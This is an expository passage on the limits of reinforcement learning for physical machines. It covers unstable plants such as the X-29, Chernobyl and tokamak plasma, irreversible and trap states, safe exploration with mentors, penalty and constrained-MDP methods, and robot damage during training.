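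The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, shows what this means in numbers. In some conditions its pitch instability had a growth rate of 6 per second, so an uncorrected error doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein likened flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good performance up to 3 radians per second. If the sensitivity rises to a flat plateau and stays there until the bandwidth runs out, Bode's integral gives the height of the plateau:

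M = exp[(π × 6 + 3) / 40] ≈ 1.7

Even the best possible controller of this form would therefore amplify disturbances by about 70 percent at some frequencies. Stein's version of the loop could tolerate at most 35 degrees of extra phase lag before it became unstable, while the military specification required 45. Several teams had searched for a controller that met the specification without finding one. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It then completed 374 test flights without incident, despite the thin margin.

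Grauer, at NASA, later checked the calculation against detailed models of the aircraft and confirmed the figure of 40 radians per second. Stein had wrongly attributed the limit to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computers; Grauer traced it to the actuators and their interaction with the control law. A well-chosen control law had raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second, so good design can recover some bandwidth. Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, and found it too imprecise for design work. The integral is useful for identifying a difficult plant early, but engineers still have to calculate the margins of the actual controller.

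Stein also stressed that no controller with limited actuators can stabilise an unstable plant from every starting point. The limit U/γ expresses this restriction. A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the control laws required. Saab redesigned the control laws, but another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before a further redesign succeeded.

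Stein's most serious example was the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, more steam in its pressure tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident in April 1986, an operator failed to engage the automatic power hold, and the power dropped to 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, until only six to eight remained in the core. The required minimum was 30. They also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When they cut the steam to a turbine for a test, the steam in the core increased, and the power controller drove in its available rods at full speed. Stein described the response as "too little control authority, applied too slowly." He cites an estimate that power reached about 100 times the rated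 level.

From the power records, Stein estimated a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, about that of a ten-foot stick, which a person can balance. The instability was much slower than the X-29's, but it was fatal because the control rods could not counter it strongly or quickly enough, which corresponds to a small U in the scalar example. Stein presented this as a simplified personal reading. A 1992 review for the International Atomic Energy Agency put more weight on a design flaw that made the rods briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. Neither the aircraft nor the reactor had a learned controller, so these cases are evidence about unstable plants and only limited evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

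### Optimal does not mean robust

A 1978 result shows that the policy with the highest expected return can be dangerously close to instability.

Control theorists had long known how to calculate an optimal controller for a linear plant, one that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. If this controller can measure the plant's whole state, the loop stays stable even if the strength of its corrections falls by almost half or increases without limit. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed that the similar guarantee many engineers hoped for does not exist when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, as most real controllers do. In Doyle's counterexample, a plant with only two state variables, the optimal controller could be so fragile that a tiny change in the strength of the plant's response made the loop unstable.

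In the shower, for example, K = 1 is the best setting if the temperature reading is fresh, because it removes the whole error in one step. But if the reading is one step old, the temperature never settles at that setting. K = 0.25 corrects the error more slowly when the reading is fresh, as assumed, but the temperature settles in both cases.

Doyle's problem is also a reinforcement learning problem, with the reward equal to minus the cost. A learning algorithm that solved it perfectly would produce the same fragile controller, so a high return is no evidence of a safety margin. Designers have to build the margin in, for example through domain randomisation, so that fragile policies score badly in training. This often works, but it protects mainly against the kinds of variation the designers thought to include.

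### A learned policy on an unstable plasma

Fusion experiments offer a direct test of reinforcement learning on a fast, unstable system. Tokamak operators often stretch the ring of hot plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better. But if a stretched plasma drifts up or down, magnetic forces push it further, and without correction its displacement grows exponentially. The plasma can then put severe electromagnetic loads on the machine.

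Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned policy for this task on a machine run by the Chinese company ENN. They report that 95 of 251 earlier discharges, or individual runs of the tokamak, ended in disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical displacement caused 77 percent of these disruptions, or about 73. The policy played no part in these discharges, which took place well before its tests, but they show how hard the machine is to control.

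The policy reads the plasma's vertical position and sets the voltage of a fast control coil, between −180 and 180 volts. It trained for 100,000 steps in a simulator that the researchers had reconstructed from one real discharge. At each step, the reward was the reduction in the plasma's distance from the target height:

r_t = |Z_{t−1}| − |Z_t|

An episode ended early if the plasma strayed 5 centimetres. The reward had no term for coil voltage or distance from instability.

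The researchers first compared three controllers on a simulated version of another discharge: the machine's usual type of PID controller, an optimal linear controller of the kind that carries the generous guarantee, and the learned policy. The optimal controller, calculated for a simplified model with two state variables, kept a large, lasting offset and never settled within 5 millimetres of the target. The policy settled in 10 milliseconds and the PID controller in 77, but the policy scored about twice as badly as the PID controller on a measure that penalises lasting errors. When the researchers added a simple integral term, like the one in a PID controller, the optimal controller's score improved tenfold and the policy's became the best of all.

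On the real machine, the frozen policy took over from the usual PID controller for a set window in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable throughout. For seven of these discharges, the researchers compared the last 100 milliseconds under the PID controller with the first 100 under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the policy used less coil voltage every time. The comparison is reasonably fair, but the PID controller always went first, so any change in the plasma between the two periods would affect the result.

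In one discharge, the policy controlled the plasma from 550 to 750 milliseconds. After 650 milliseconds, the operators' programme began to reduce the plasma current, which changed how the plasma responded. The policy stayed fixed while the plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues conclude that this phase will need more robust designs, or controllers that adapt during the discharge.

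The study is good evidence that a learned policy can stabilise a plant of this kind for a fraction of a second. It reports no disruption rate for the policy, and success over such short periods would not be comparable with a disruption rate for whole discharges.

### Who controls the fastest loop?

Other teams working on real tokamaks have divided the work differently between learned and conventional controllers. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a policy to control the plasma's current and position on the same machine for up to 650 milliseconds. But they left the fast vertical coils to a PID controller, because the policy's computing time made the delay, τ in the scalar example, too long for the fast loop.

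Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to control the plasma in DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The network reads the raw magnetic sensors and issues commands every quarter of a millisecond. At first they kept the machine's separate vertical controller, which acts five times as often, to support it. Three seconds into one discharge they switched that controller off, and the network held the plasma just as well until the end.

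In the same discharge, however, the heating power was higher than in the reference case for training, and the outer edge of the plasma moved significantly closer to the wall. A later version, trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure, did better. Over 11 discharges it usually kept the average error in the plasma's shape below 1.2 centimetres, but its errors in the height of one important point on the boundary were still about 4 centimetres.

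Sensors are also part of the feedback loop, and they can fail. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a policy in episodes where each magnetic sensor had a 30 percent chance of being blanked out. The policy then commanded the coils on DIII-D through two manoeuvres in which the target shape changed. Before each discharge, staff checked which sensors were not working and kept that list fixed, so these runs did not test how the policy responds when a sensor fails partway through.

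Some plasma properties change more slowly and leave more time for corrections. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a policy adjusted how fast different layers of the plasma rotated in a DIII-D discharge. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues controlled rotation and electron temperature on DIII-D. They considered learning on the tokamak itself impractical because of safety and cost, so they trained their policy on a model built from about 16,000 past discharges.

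Many designers still leave control of the fastest instability to a conventional controller. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, did so even in a simulation, where losing the plasma does no damage. The DIII-D and EXL-50U experiments show that this division is optional, at least for short periods in familiar conditions.

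### The reply that reinforcement learning practises its own mistakes

Defenders of reinforcement learning can point out that it handles growing errors better than imitation learning, the main alternative way to train a network. In imitation learning, a network copies an expert's recorded decisions. The recordings contain mostly situations that the expert's good decisions led to. If the network makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that no recording covers, make another mistake there and drift further from the recorded situations.

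Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this compounding of errors in 2010. Suppose a copied policy has a small chance ε of a mistake at each of T steps and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The first mistake is about equally likely at any step, so it spoils half the run on average, and the expected number of wrong steps is about εT²/2. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, that is 0.5 wrong steps per run. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would be 0.01, fifty times fewer. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed a remedy in which the learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the right actions, and the learner trains on those examples as well.

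Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage from the start because the policy acts in a closed loop during training. Its own mistakes determine much of what it sees next, and it earns more reward if it recovers from them. The EXL-50U policy overshot its target in simulation many times before it controlled a real plasma.

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested whether a reinforcement learning policy corrects errors or only replays actions memorised for each target. In a simulated tokamak, they added a false offset to the measured energy of the plasma without changing the target. The policy changed its commands in response to the measurement, as a feedback controller should. However, any feedback controller that brings a false reading to the target moves the true value off target by the size of the offset.

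The reply is right about imitation, but the policy practises only on the mistakes that occur in its simulator, with the simulator's delays, growth rates and motor strengths. If errors grow faster in the real plant, or its motors are weaker, a recovery that worked in training may come too late. The policy also gets little practice near failure, because many training episodes end there. The EXL-50U episodes stopped at 5 centimetres, so the policy never learned what to do beyond that distance. Practice cannot help once the plant has passed U/γ.

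### When people are part of the loop

People react to machines, so they can also complete a feedback loop. Stein counted Chernobyl's operators and their operating rules as part of the plant's control system. On a road, the drivers around a car play a similar role, and errors can grow from one driver to the next even when each car is easy to control.

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2008 how small errors can grow by asking 22 drivers to follow one another around a 230-metre circular track at a steady speed. The track had no junctions or obstacles, but small differences in speed grew into a wave of stopping and starting that travelled backwards through the cars. If each driver brakes 5 percent harder than the driver in front, a light tap on the brakes becomes more than two and a half times as strong after 20 cars.

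A driverless car can therefore brake for a harmless shadow, avoid hitting anything and still contribute to a collision several cars behind it. A test that measures only the car's own path would not detect this. The same kind of loop can also make traffic smoother. In experiments published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues put one computer-controlled car among about 20 human drivers on a similar circular track, and its steadier driving damped the waves. Its controllers were designed by hand, but a learned policy could in principle do the same.

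People also change their behaviour over weeks and months. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop for them, more of them may step into the road without waiting. The cars would then have to brake more often, in situations that were rare in their training data. Waymo's simulated traffic reacts to its cars within a scene, but it can include a change of habit like this only if the developers model it or the cars have already begun to record it.

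## Irreversibility and states with no way back

The second premise of the argument is that physical machines can reach states they cannot recover from. A growing error matters most when it leads to one of these states. A car that has drifted half a metre can steer back into its lane, but it cannot undo a collision with a cyclist. Most cases fall between these two.

### Three degrees of reversibility

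A change is reversible if the available actions can return the system to its earlier state, or to one just as good, using negligible resources. It is recoverable with losses if the system can return to acceptable operation but doing so uses up valuable resources such as time, material or labor. It is irreversible if no available sequence of actions leads back, however many resources are used. A trap state is a state from which no available action leads back to acceptable operation.

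Whether a state is irreversible depends partly on what help is available. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot reach the floor to retrieve it. A person can put the object back in a few seconds, but the same fall would be irreversible for a robot working alone on Mars. Their algorithm learns to recognise and avoid states that the robot cannot get out of by itself, and to ask for help if it enters one anyway.

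### The point of no return comes before the failure

For the unstable plant described earlier, recovery becomes impossible once the deviation reaches U/γ, however healthy the plant still looks. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the recoverable set for any plant whose behaviour is deterministic. Let X_F be the states that count as failure. The recoverable set, which they call the viability kernel, is

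X_V = { x : some controller keeps the plant out of X_F at all later times }.

Outside this set, the plant may not have failed yet, but it will fail within a finite time whatever the controller does.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, with no room to swerve. If its brakes can slow it by at most 7 metres per second each second, it needs 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. When the car is 25 metres from the lorry, it is undamaged and every component works, but it has left the recoverable set. Even with full braking, it will hit the lorry 1.8 seconds later at about 7 metres per second. An emergency stop pressed during those 1.8 seconds can reduce the damage but cannot prevent the crash.

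The decisive mistake is therefore an action taken while the car could still have stopped. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls an action viable if it keeps the next state inside the recoverable set. If a log records only the impact, an engineer still has to work out which earlier action was the first unviable one.

Finding the boundary of the set requires a good model of the plant, and the calculation is hard for complicated machines. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a time-limited definition, in which a state is unviable if failure within a fixed horizon is unavoidable with high probability. The limit makes the problem more manageable, but it can miss states where failure is unavoidable but slow. A five-second horizon would catch the car in the example but miss a tank that is bound to overflow in an hour.

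### Whose state, and over what time?

*Learning State Representations via Retracing in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a falling android as its example of an irreversible transition, because no valid action can put the android back where it was a moment before. That is true over half a second, but within a minute a robot that can stand up is back on its feet with only a few scratches. In other cases too, whether a transition is reversible depends on how much time is allowed and whether lasting changes such as scratches count.

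| Event | Back within a minute | Back within a year | Never back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot falls and stands up | Its posture | A cracked casing, after a repair | Anything irreplaceable that it fell on |
| A chemical batch spoils | Nothing | The reactor, after cleaning | The raw materials |
| A bearing wears | Nothing | The machine, with a new bearing | The old bearing |
| A robot breaks a person's arm | The robot | The arm, in most cases | The weeks of pain and lost work |

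Whether the broken arm counts as irreversible depends on whose state we consider. If the policy's state consists of joint angles and motor speeds, the robot can return to exactly its state before the accident, and the accident counts as reversible. A learner can protect only what its designers include in its state or its reward.

Wear is a different problem. No single step does noticeable harm, so checking actions one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, yet a million steps may ruin a bearing. Wear has no clear point of no return to watch for, and engineers usually manage it with maintenance schedules.

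*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes precedence, a statistic that Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced to estimate irreversibility from data. It measures how often one state comes after another across many recorded runs. If broken vases always come after whole ones, the score for that order is close to 1. If the two states occur in either order equally often, the score is about 0.5, which suggests that the change is reversible. However, the score depends on the policy that produced the runs. If a robot only ever patrolled from the door to the window, that ordinary walk would look irreversible. The records must also include some broken vases, so the damage must already have happened in some runs.

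### Ergodicity and the free reset

Much of learning theory rules out traps by assuming ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other under a suitable policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe this informally as the condition that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that researchers present it as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

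The assumption matters because most guarantees in this field depend on the learner trying every option. Theorists measure a learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with some reference policy. They typically prove that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The learner samples every option often enough to know which is best, and the reward lost on bad samples becomes negligible when averaged over a long run. This works only if the learner can recover from each bad sample.

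Simulators satisfy the assumption that every state has a way back, because a reset can return the agent to the start from any state, even a wreck. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) identify such resets and the direct assumption that no action has irreversible effects as the two usual ways in which reinforcement learning theory rules out catastrophe.

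A learner that explores on a physical machine must balance what it can learn from an action against the risk of breaking the hardware, which would then have to be repaired or replaced. A policy that trains in simulation and then runs with frozen weights avoids this tradeoff, although its mistakes are still more serious when they can't be undone.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a controller will run for T steps and has two actions. The known action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The other action has never been tried on this plant, and it leads either to a better way of operating that gives 1 per step forever (world A) or to a trap that gives 0 forever (world B). The two worlds look identical as long as the controller keeps to the known action.

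Suppose the learner tries the unknown action at the outset with probability p, and otherwise never tries it.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total | T | T/2 |
| Learner's expected total | pT + (1 − p)T/2 | (1 − p)T/2 |
| Expected loss | (1 − p)T/2 | pT/2 |

The two losses add up to T/2, so the loss in the worse world is at least T/4. The learner can do no better than toss a coin. Over a million steps, its expected loss is at least 250,000 in one of the two worlds, and the average loss per step does not shrink as the number of steps grows.

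Waiting doesn't help either. A learner that tries the unknown action after k steps loses k/2 in world A and (T − k)/2 in world B, which again add up to T/2. Learning can't remove this loss, because the known action provides no information about the unknown one, and in world B the learner gets that information only by stepping into the trap.

Adding an exit to the trap turns this impossible problem into a trivial one. Suppose that in world B the unknown action gives a reward of 0 for one step and then returns the plant to normal. The learner can then try the action once, losing nothing in world A and 1/2 in world B, however long the run lasts.

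The example concerns the worst case. An engineer who knew that nine plants in ten were like world A could reasonably accept a one-in-ten chance of the trap, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the run. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They sort the ways around it into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the learner prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help.

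### Exploring only where there is a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel took the second route. They point out that people learn dangerous skills by avoiding situations they can't get back from. A novice with a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground and puts it down again, keeping it low enough to land safely if switched off. A skier avoids slopes that lead into a valley with no lift.

They turned this habit into a constraint on exploration. The learner starts from a home state and follows an exploration policy until somebody recalls it at an unpredictable time. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

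Pr(the learner gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how the plant behaves. A single return policy must work for every version of the plant that the learner considers possible. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough if the learner cannot tell whether it lies to the left or to the right.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method answers every case quickly. Their proof translates a type of logic puzzle known to be hard into a question about getting home. They then replaced the constraint with a stricter one that a computer can handle efficiently. Every policy it accepts is δ-safe, but it also rejects some safe ones.

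In a simulated test of the method, a rover explored two square kilometres of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in one. The restricted explorer removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain with δ at 0.98, and about eleven times as much with δ at 0.70. The constraint improved exploration here because a stuck rover learns very little.

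Exploring that terrain meant accepting some risk, because safe exploration was impossible with δ at 1. A level of 0.98 allows a failure to return one time in fifty, which might be acceptable for a cheap rover but not for a car. The method also needs roughly correct prior beliefs about the plant. The simulated rover had height maps taken from orbit and could measure nearby ground before driving onto it.

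Being able to return is also different from being safe. In a later test on Martian terrain, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared a method that checked for both with methods that checked for only one. The method that checked only for safety quickly reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The method that checked only for a way back classified every state as reachable and behaved unsafely. The method that checked for both covered more than 80 percent of the ground that a rover could safely reach.

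### An agent in a trap can count as optimal

Theorists could instead use a weaker standard, called asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually performs as well as possible *from wherever it has ended up*. An agent in a trap meets this standard, because no other policy would do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this undemanding standard is dangerous. They assume that the true environment offers no way to collect near-maximal reward forever. If an agent had tried some course of action only a finite number of times, there would be a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen but in which one more try leads to maximal reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the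 agent has to try again, so it tries every course of action infinitely often.

If the agent can still destroy itself, some of those tries each carry at least a small probability ε of destroying it, and its chance of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 37 percent after a thousand such tries and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, and Cohen and colleagues regard losing that ability as a kind of incapacity.

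This theorem concerns infinite time and agents that cannot rule out any computable environment. No chemical plant is run by such an agent, and a frozen policy does not explore, so the theorem cannot be used to predict accident rates. It does show that "learns to act optimally in any environment" is a bad specification for a machine that can break.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. They compare this to parents letting children take some risks and not others: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a small grid world full of traps, it deferred on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random.

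Mentee needs a mentor whom its designers trust not to cause a disaster, and it needs initial beliefs that assign some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. Even then, only its exploration is safe. When it chooses its own actions, it can still generalise badly and enter a state with no way back.

### What asking for help requires

Plaut, Zhu and Russell dropped the initial beliefs about the environment and asked what a learner could achieve with only a mentor's help. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Small risks lower a product much more than an average because they compound from step to step.

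Their first result is that a learner that asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and lets the right action in each be unrelated to the right action in the others, so the learner has to guess in any region where it has not asked. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

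The positive result needs further assumptions. The learner must know a class of policies to which the mentor's belongs, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The mentor must be safe, because the guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well. Finally, advice must carry over between similar situations, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then

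|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The learner follows its own prediction in situations close to ones it has asked about, and asks again everywhere else. Both its fraction of questions and its total extra risk of catastrophe then shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer.

The 2025 paper extends this to a learner that also has to earn reward, in an environment with traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It assumes the learner sees the whole state and can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The limit on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constant factors, that allows roughly 530,000 questions in a million steps.

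Two of these assumptions are harder to meet with physical machines. The first is local generalisation, which is weakest at the edge of a recoverable set. In the braking example, coasting for another twentieth of a second is harmless 30 metres from the lorry but makes a crash unavoidable at 29 metres. The second is that the mentor can answer before the next action. A person can do that for a heating network but not for a plant whose errors double every 7 milliseconds.

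### Would a large enough penalty solve the problem?

A designer might reply that the right reward would solve all of this, because a policy that maximises reward will not crash if the penalty for crashing is a million points.

This is largely right as a statement about optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues proved it for deterministic plants that fail within a bounded time after leaving the recoverable set. For each such plant, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller is safe and performs the original task as well as any safe controller can.

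The necessary penalty grows roughly as 1/γ^D, where γ is the discount factor and D is the number of steps between the point of no return and the failure. For the Darmstadt heating policy at γ = 0.99, a failure one day away would need a penalty about 125 times as large as an immediate one. Designers often cannot calculate the minimum penalty, but they can choose a generous one.

Entropy regularisation, a common training method that adds a bonus for varied actions, weakens the guarantee. Massiani and colleagues found that no finite penalty then reproduces the safe solution exactly, because the policy always keeps some probability of taking a fatal action. A large enough penalty makes the policy's most likely action safe, so a designer can deploy a controller that takes only that action. In their experiments, the bonus also pushed policies away from states with few safe options, which made them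 more robust to disturbances in their actions.

Penalties also work badly when the designer wants to allow a small risk, as designers of real machines must. In one small example from *Safe Value Functions*, the best permitted policy takes a dangerous action 10 percent of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so training could produce any of them.

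The proof concerns the policy at the end of training, but a learner on a real machine has to go through training to reach that policy. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents avoid a catastrophic action only after they have tried it, so they cannot learn a task without any catastrophes. In the two-world example, a penalty for entering the trap increases the loss from a wrong choice but doesn't help the learner tell which world it is in. If the penalty is 9T, the learner's best strategy is to try the unknown action with probability 1/20, and the worst-case loss it can guarantee rises from 0.25T to 0.475T. The learner becomes safer mainly by forgoing most of what it could gain from the action in world A.

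A learner can also forget what a penalty taught it. *Trial without Error* tracked an agent that had mastered the video game Pong while its weights kept changing. Its probability of choosing an action marked as catastrophic kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) saw agents periodically return to catastrophic states even in toy problems. Both studies used algorithms that are now about ten years old. Freezing the weights prevents this kind of forgetting, which is one more reason to freeze them before deployment.

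Training in a simulator answers most of these points, because the learner can incur the penalty there as often as necessary. But the simulator may get the probability of a crash wrong. Suppose a shortcut saves one point each time and a crash loses 10,000. The shortcut is worth taking only if it causes a crash less than once in 10,000 uses. If it really causes one in 1,000 but the simulator produces one in 100,000, the policy will learn to take it. The designer could correct for this by raising the penalty above 100,000, but only if they knew about the error, and the policy would then be too cautious about risks that the simulator gets right. If the simulator never produces the crash, no penalty has any effect.

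The same thing can happen to a controller that plans with a learned model. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, describe an agent that can walk straight across thin ice in 10 steps or go around it in 20. Half the time, the ice breaks and the agent is stuck for the rest of a 50-step episode. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. But a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the two outcomes, a state between crossing and falling that never occurs. This prediction contains no fall, so a penalty for falling would not change the planner's choice. Chowdhury and colleagues' planner samples several separate futures and scores each by its expected time to the goal. It achieved the highest average success rate across nine test tasks. It could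 learn that a fall was permanent because its training data contained falls and no recoveries.

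## Learning by trial and error on real hardware

When a policy learns by trial and error on a real machine, the machine falls, and somebody has to pick it up and repair it. Most of the policies described so far were trained in a simulator and ran on the machine with frozen weights, which avoided this problem. Some researchers still want machines to learn during use, because wear, dirt and new surroundings affect a machine in ways its designers did not foresee. How practical this is depends on how much damage exploration does and how many failures the policy needs before it improves.

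### What exploration does to a robot

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot designed to withstand exploration. It weighs 1.2 kilograms and has a round body and four legs, like the simulated "ant" that researchers have long used as a test problem. The robot learned to walk from scratch in all five 80-minute trials with each of two very different learning algorithms.

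One of the algorithms, soft actor-critic, starts with 2,000 random commands, one every 0.12 seconds, so the legs jerk about for four minutes. The researchers reduced this from the usual 5,000 because random actions could damage the robot, and the algorithm learned about as well. The other algorithm, SARSA(λ), picks one of eight preset leg movements every half second. About a quarter of its picks are random throughout the 80-minute trial, or roughly 2,400 random movements.

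The robot survives this because its motors are stronger than it needs and its legs cannot hit each other. If it rolls onto its back, it can keep walking that way. It earns reward for moving in a given direction, and the direction reverses whenever it leaves a circle 30 centimetres in radius, so nobody has to carry it back to the start. The team had considered a humanoid walking task, but a person would have had to reset the robot by hand repeatedly.

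Even this robot gradually wore holes in its feet, and the team had to fit them with rubbery socks. Walking also ground fine dust off the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction under the feet. A hip cover fractured and leg housings cracked during development, and a leg broke during one learning run. The power and data cables sometimes wound around the legs, and an experimenter had to stop the run to untangle them. When the team stalled the joints of a cheaper version under a heavy load, a knee motor overheated and shut down after about half an hour.

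Repairs were quick (the broken leg took ten minutes), but holes and dust also affect the learning. A movement that worked early in a run may slip by the end, so the learner's early experience gradually becomes outdated.

Some learning methods use far more attempts. An 80-minute trial of soft actor-critic on the ant amounts to about 40,000 steps. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) used PPO, another popular model-free algorithm, to train a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The robot fell about 17,500 times over 16 million steps. If a person took one minute to set a real robot upright after each fall, that alone would take about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

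### A budget for damage

Researchers usually express a limit on such damage as a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, for example 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and the learner must

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d.

The sums run over an episode, and d is the cost budget. Designers decide how many falls they will accept, instead of how many points of reward to deduct for each fall, as they would with a penalty.

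However, E is an average, so it can hide a rare disaster, just as the formula for risk can. Suppose the cost is the repair bill and the limit d is 100 euros per episode. One robot does 110 euros' worth of scratches in every episode. Another does no damage in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000 but starts a million-euro fire in the remaining one. The first robot exceeds the limit, but the second meets it because its average is exactly 100 euros.

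The second robot would probably look even better when measured. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) usually estimates costs from batches of 128 episodes. A batch of that size would include the fire only about 1.3 percent of the time, and the robot's measured cost would be zero in all the other batches.

Setting d to zero would close this loophole, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if they practically never occur. But a learner that is still uncertain how its machine behaves can rarely show that an action carries no risk. Another remedy is to limit the probability of entering particular dangerous states, which Wendl and colleagues and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* both leave for future work.

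### Why learners exceed the budget during training

The common way to solve the constrained problem is to turn it back into an ordinary one. Let J_r be a policy's expected total reward and J_c its expected total cost. The learner maximises

J_r − λ (J_c − d),

where λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price for breaking the constraint. After each round of training, the price changes in proportion to how far the cost was over or under budget:

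λ_new = λ_old + α (J_c − d).

Suppose the cost limit is 1 per episode, the untrained policy has a cost of 5, the step size α is 0.1 and the penalty weight starts at zero. If each unit of penalty weight lowers the policy's cost by 2, the policy meets the limit when the weight reaches 2. The cost falls from 5 to 4.2, 3.56 and 3.05 over the first three updates and is still 1.43 after ten, so every policy up to that point exceeds the limit.

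Other numbers would give the same pattern, because the penalty weight is α times the sum of all past excesses. With α = 0.1, those excesses must add up to 2/0.1 = 20 before the weight can rise from 0 to 2. A larger α reduces this total but makes the weight swing more. Designers could start with a higher weight, but they would have to guess the right value.

In practice, a policy takes several updates to respond to a new penalty for violations. The penalty keeps rising in the meantime, and the policy becomes too cautious. The penalty then falls and the violations return. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the rule for updating the penalty is a PID controller with only its integral term. Earlier researchers had added the other two terms to dampen the swings. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the disturbances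 that push violations off target, and they start with a loose safety limit that tightens gradually. This reduced violations by up to 74 percent on simulated benchmarks. But deliberately allowing violations early in training, though reasonable in a simulator, is a poor choice on an expensive robot.

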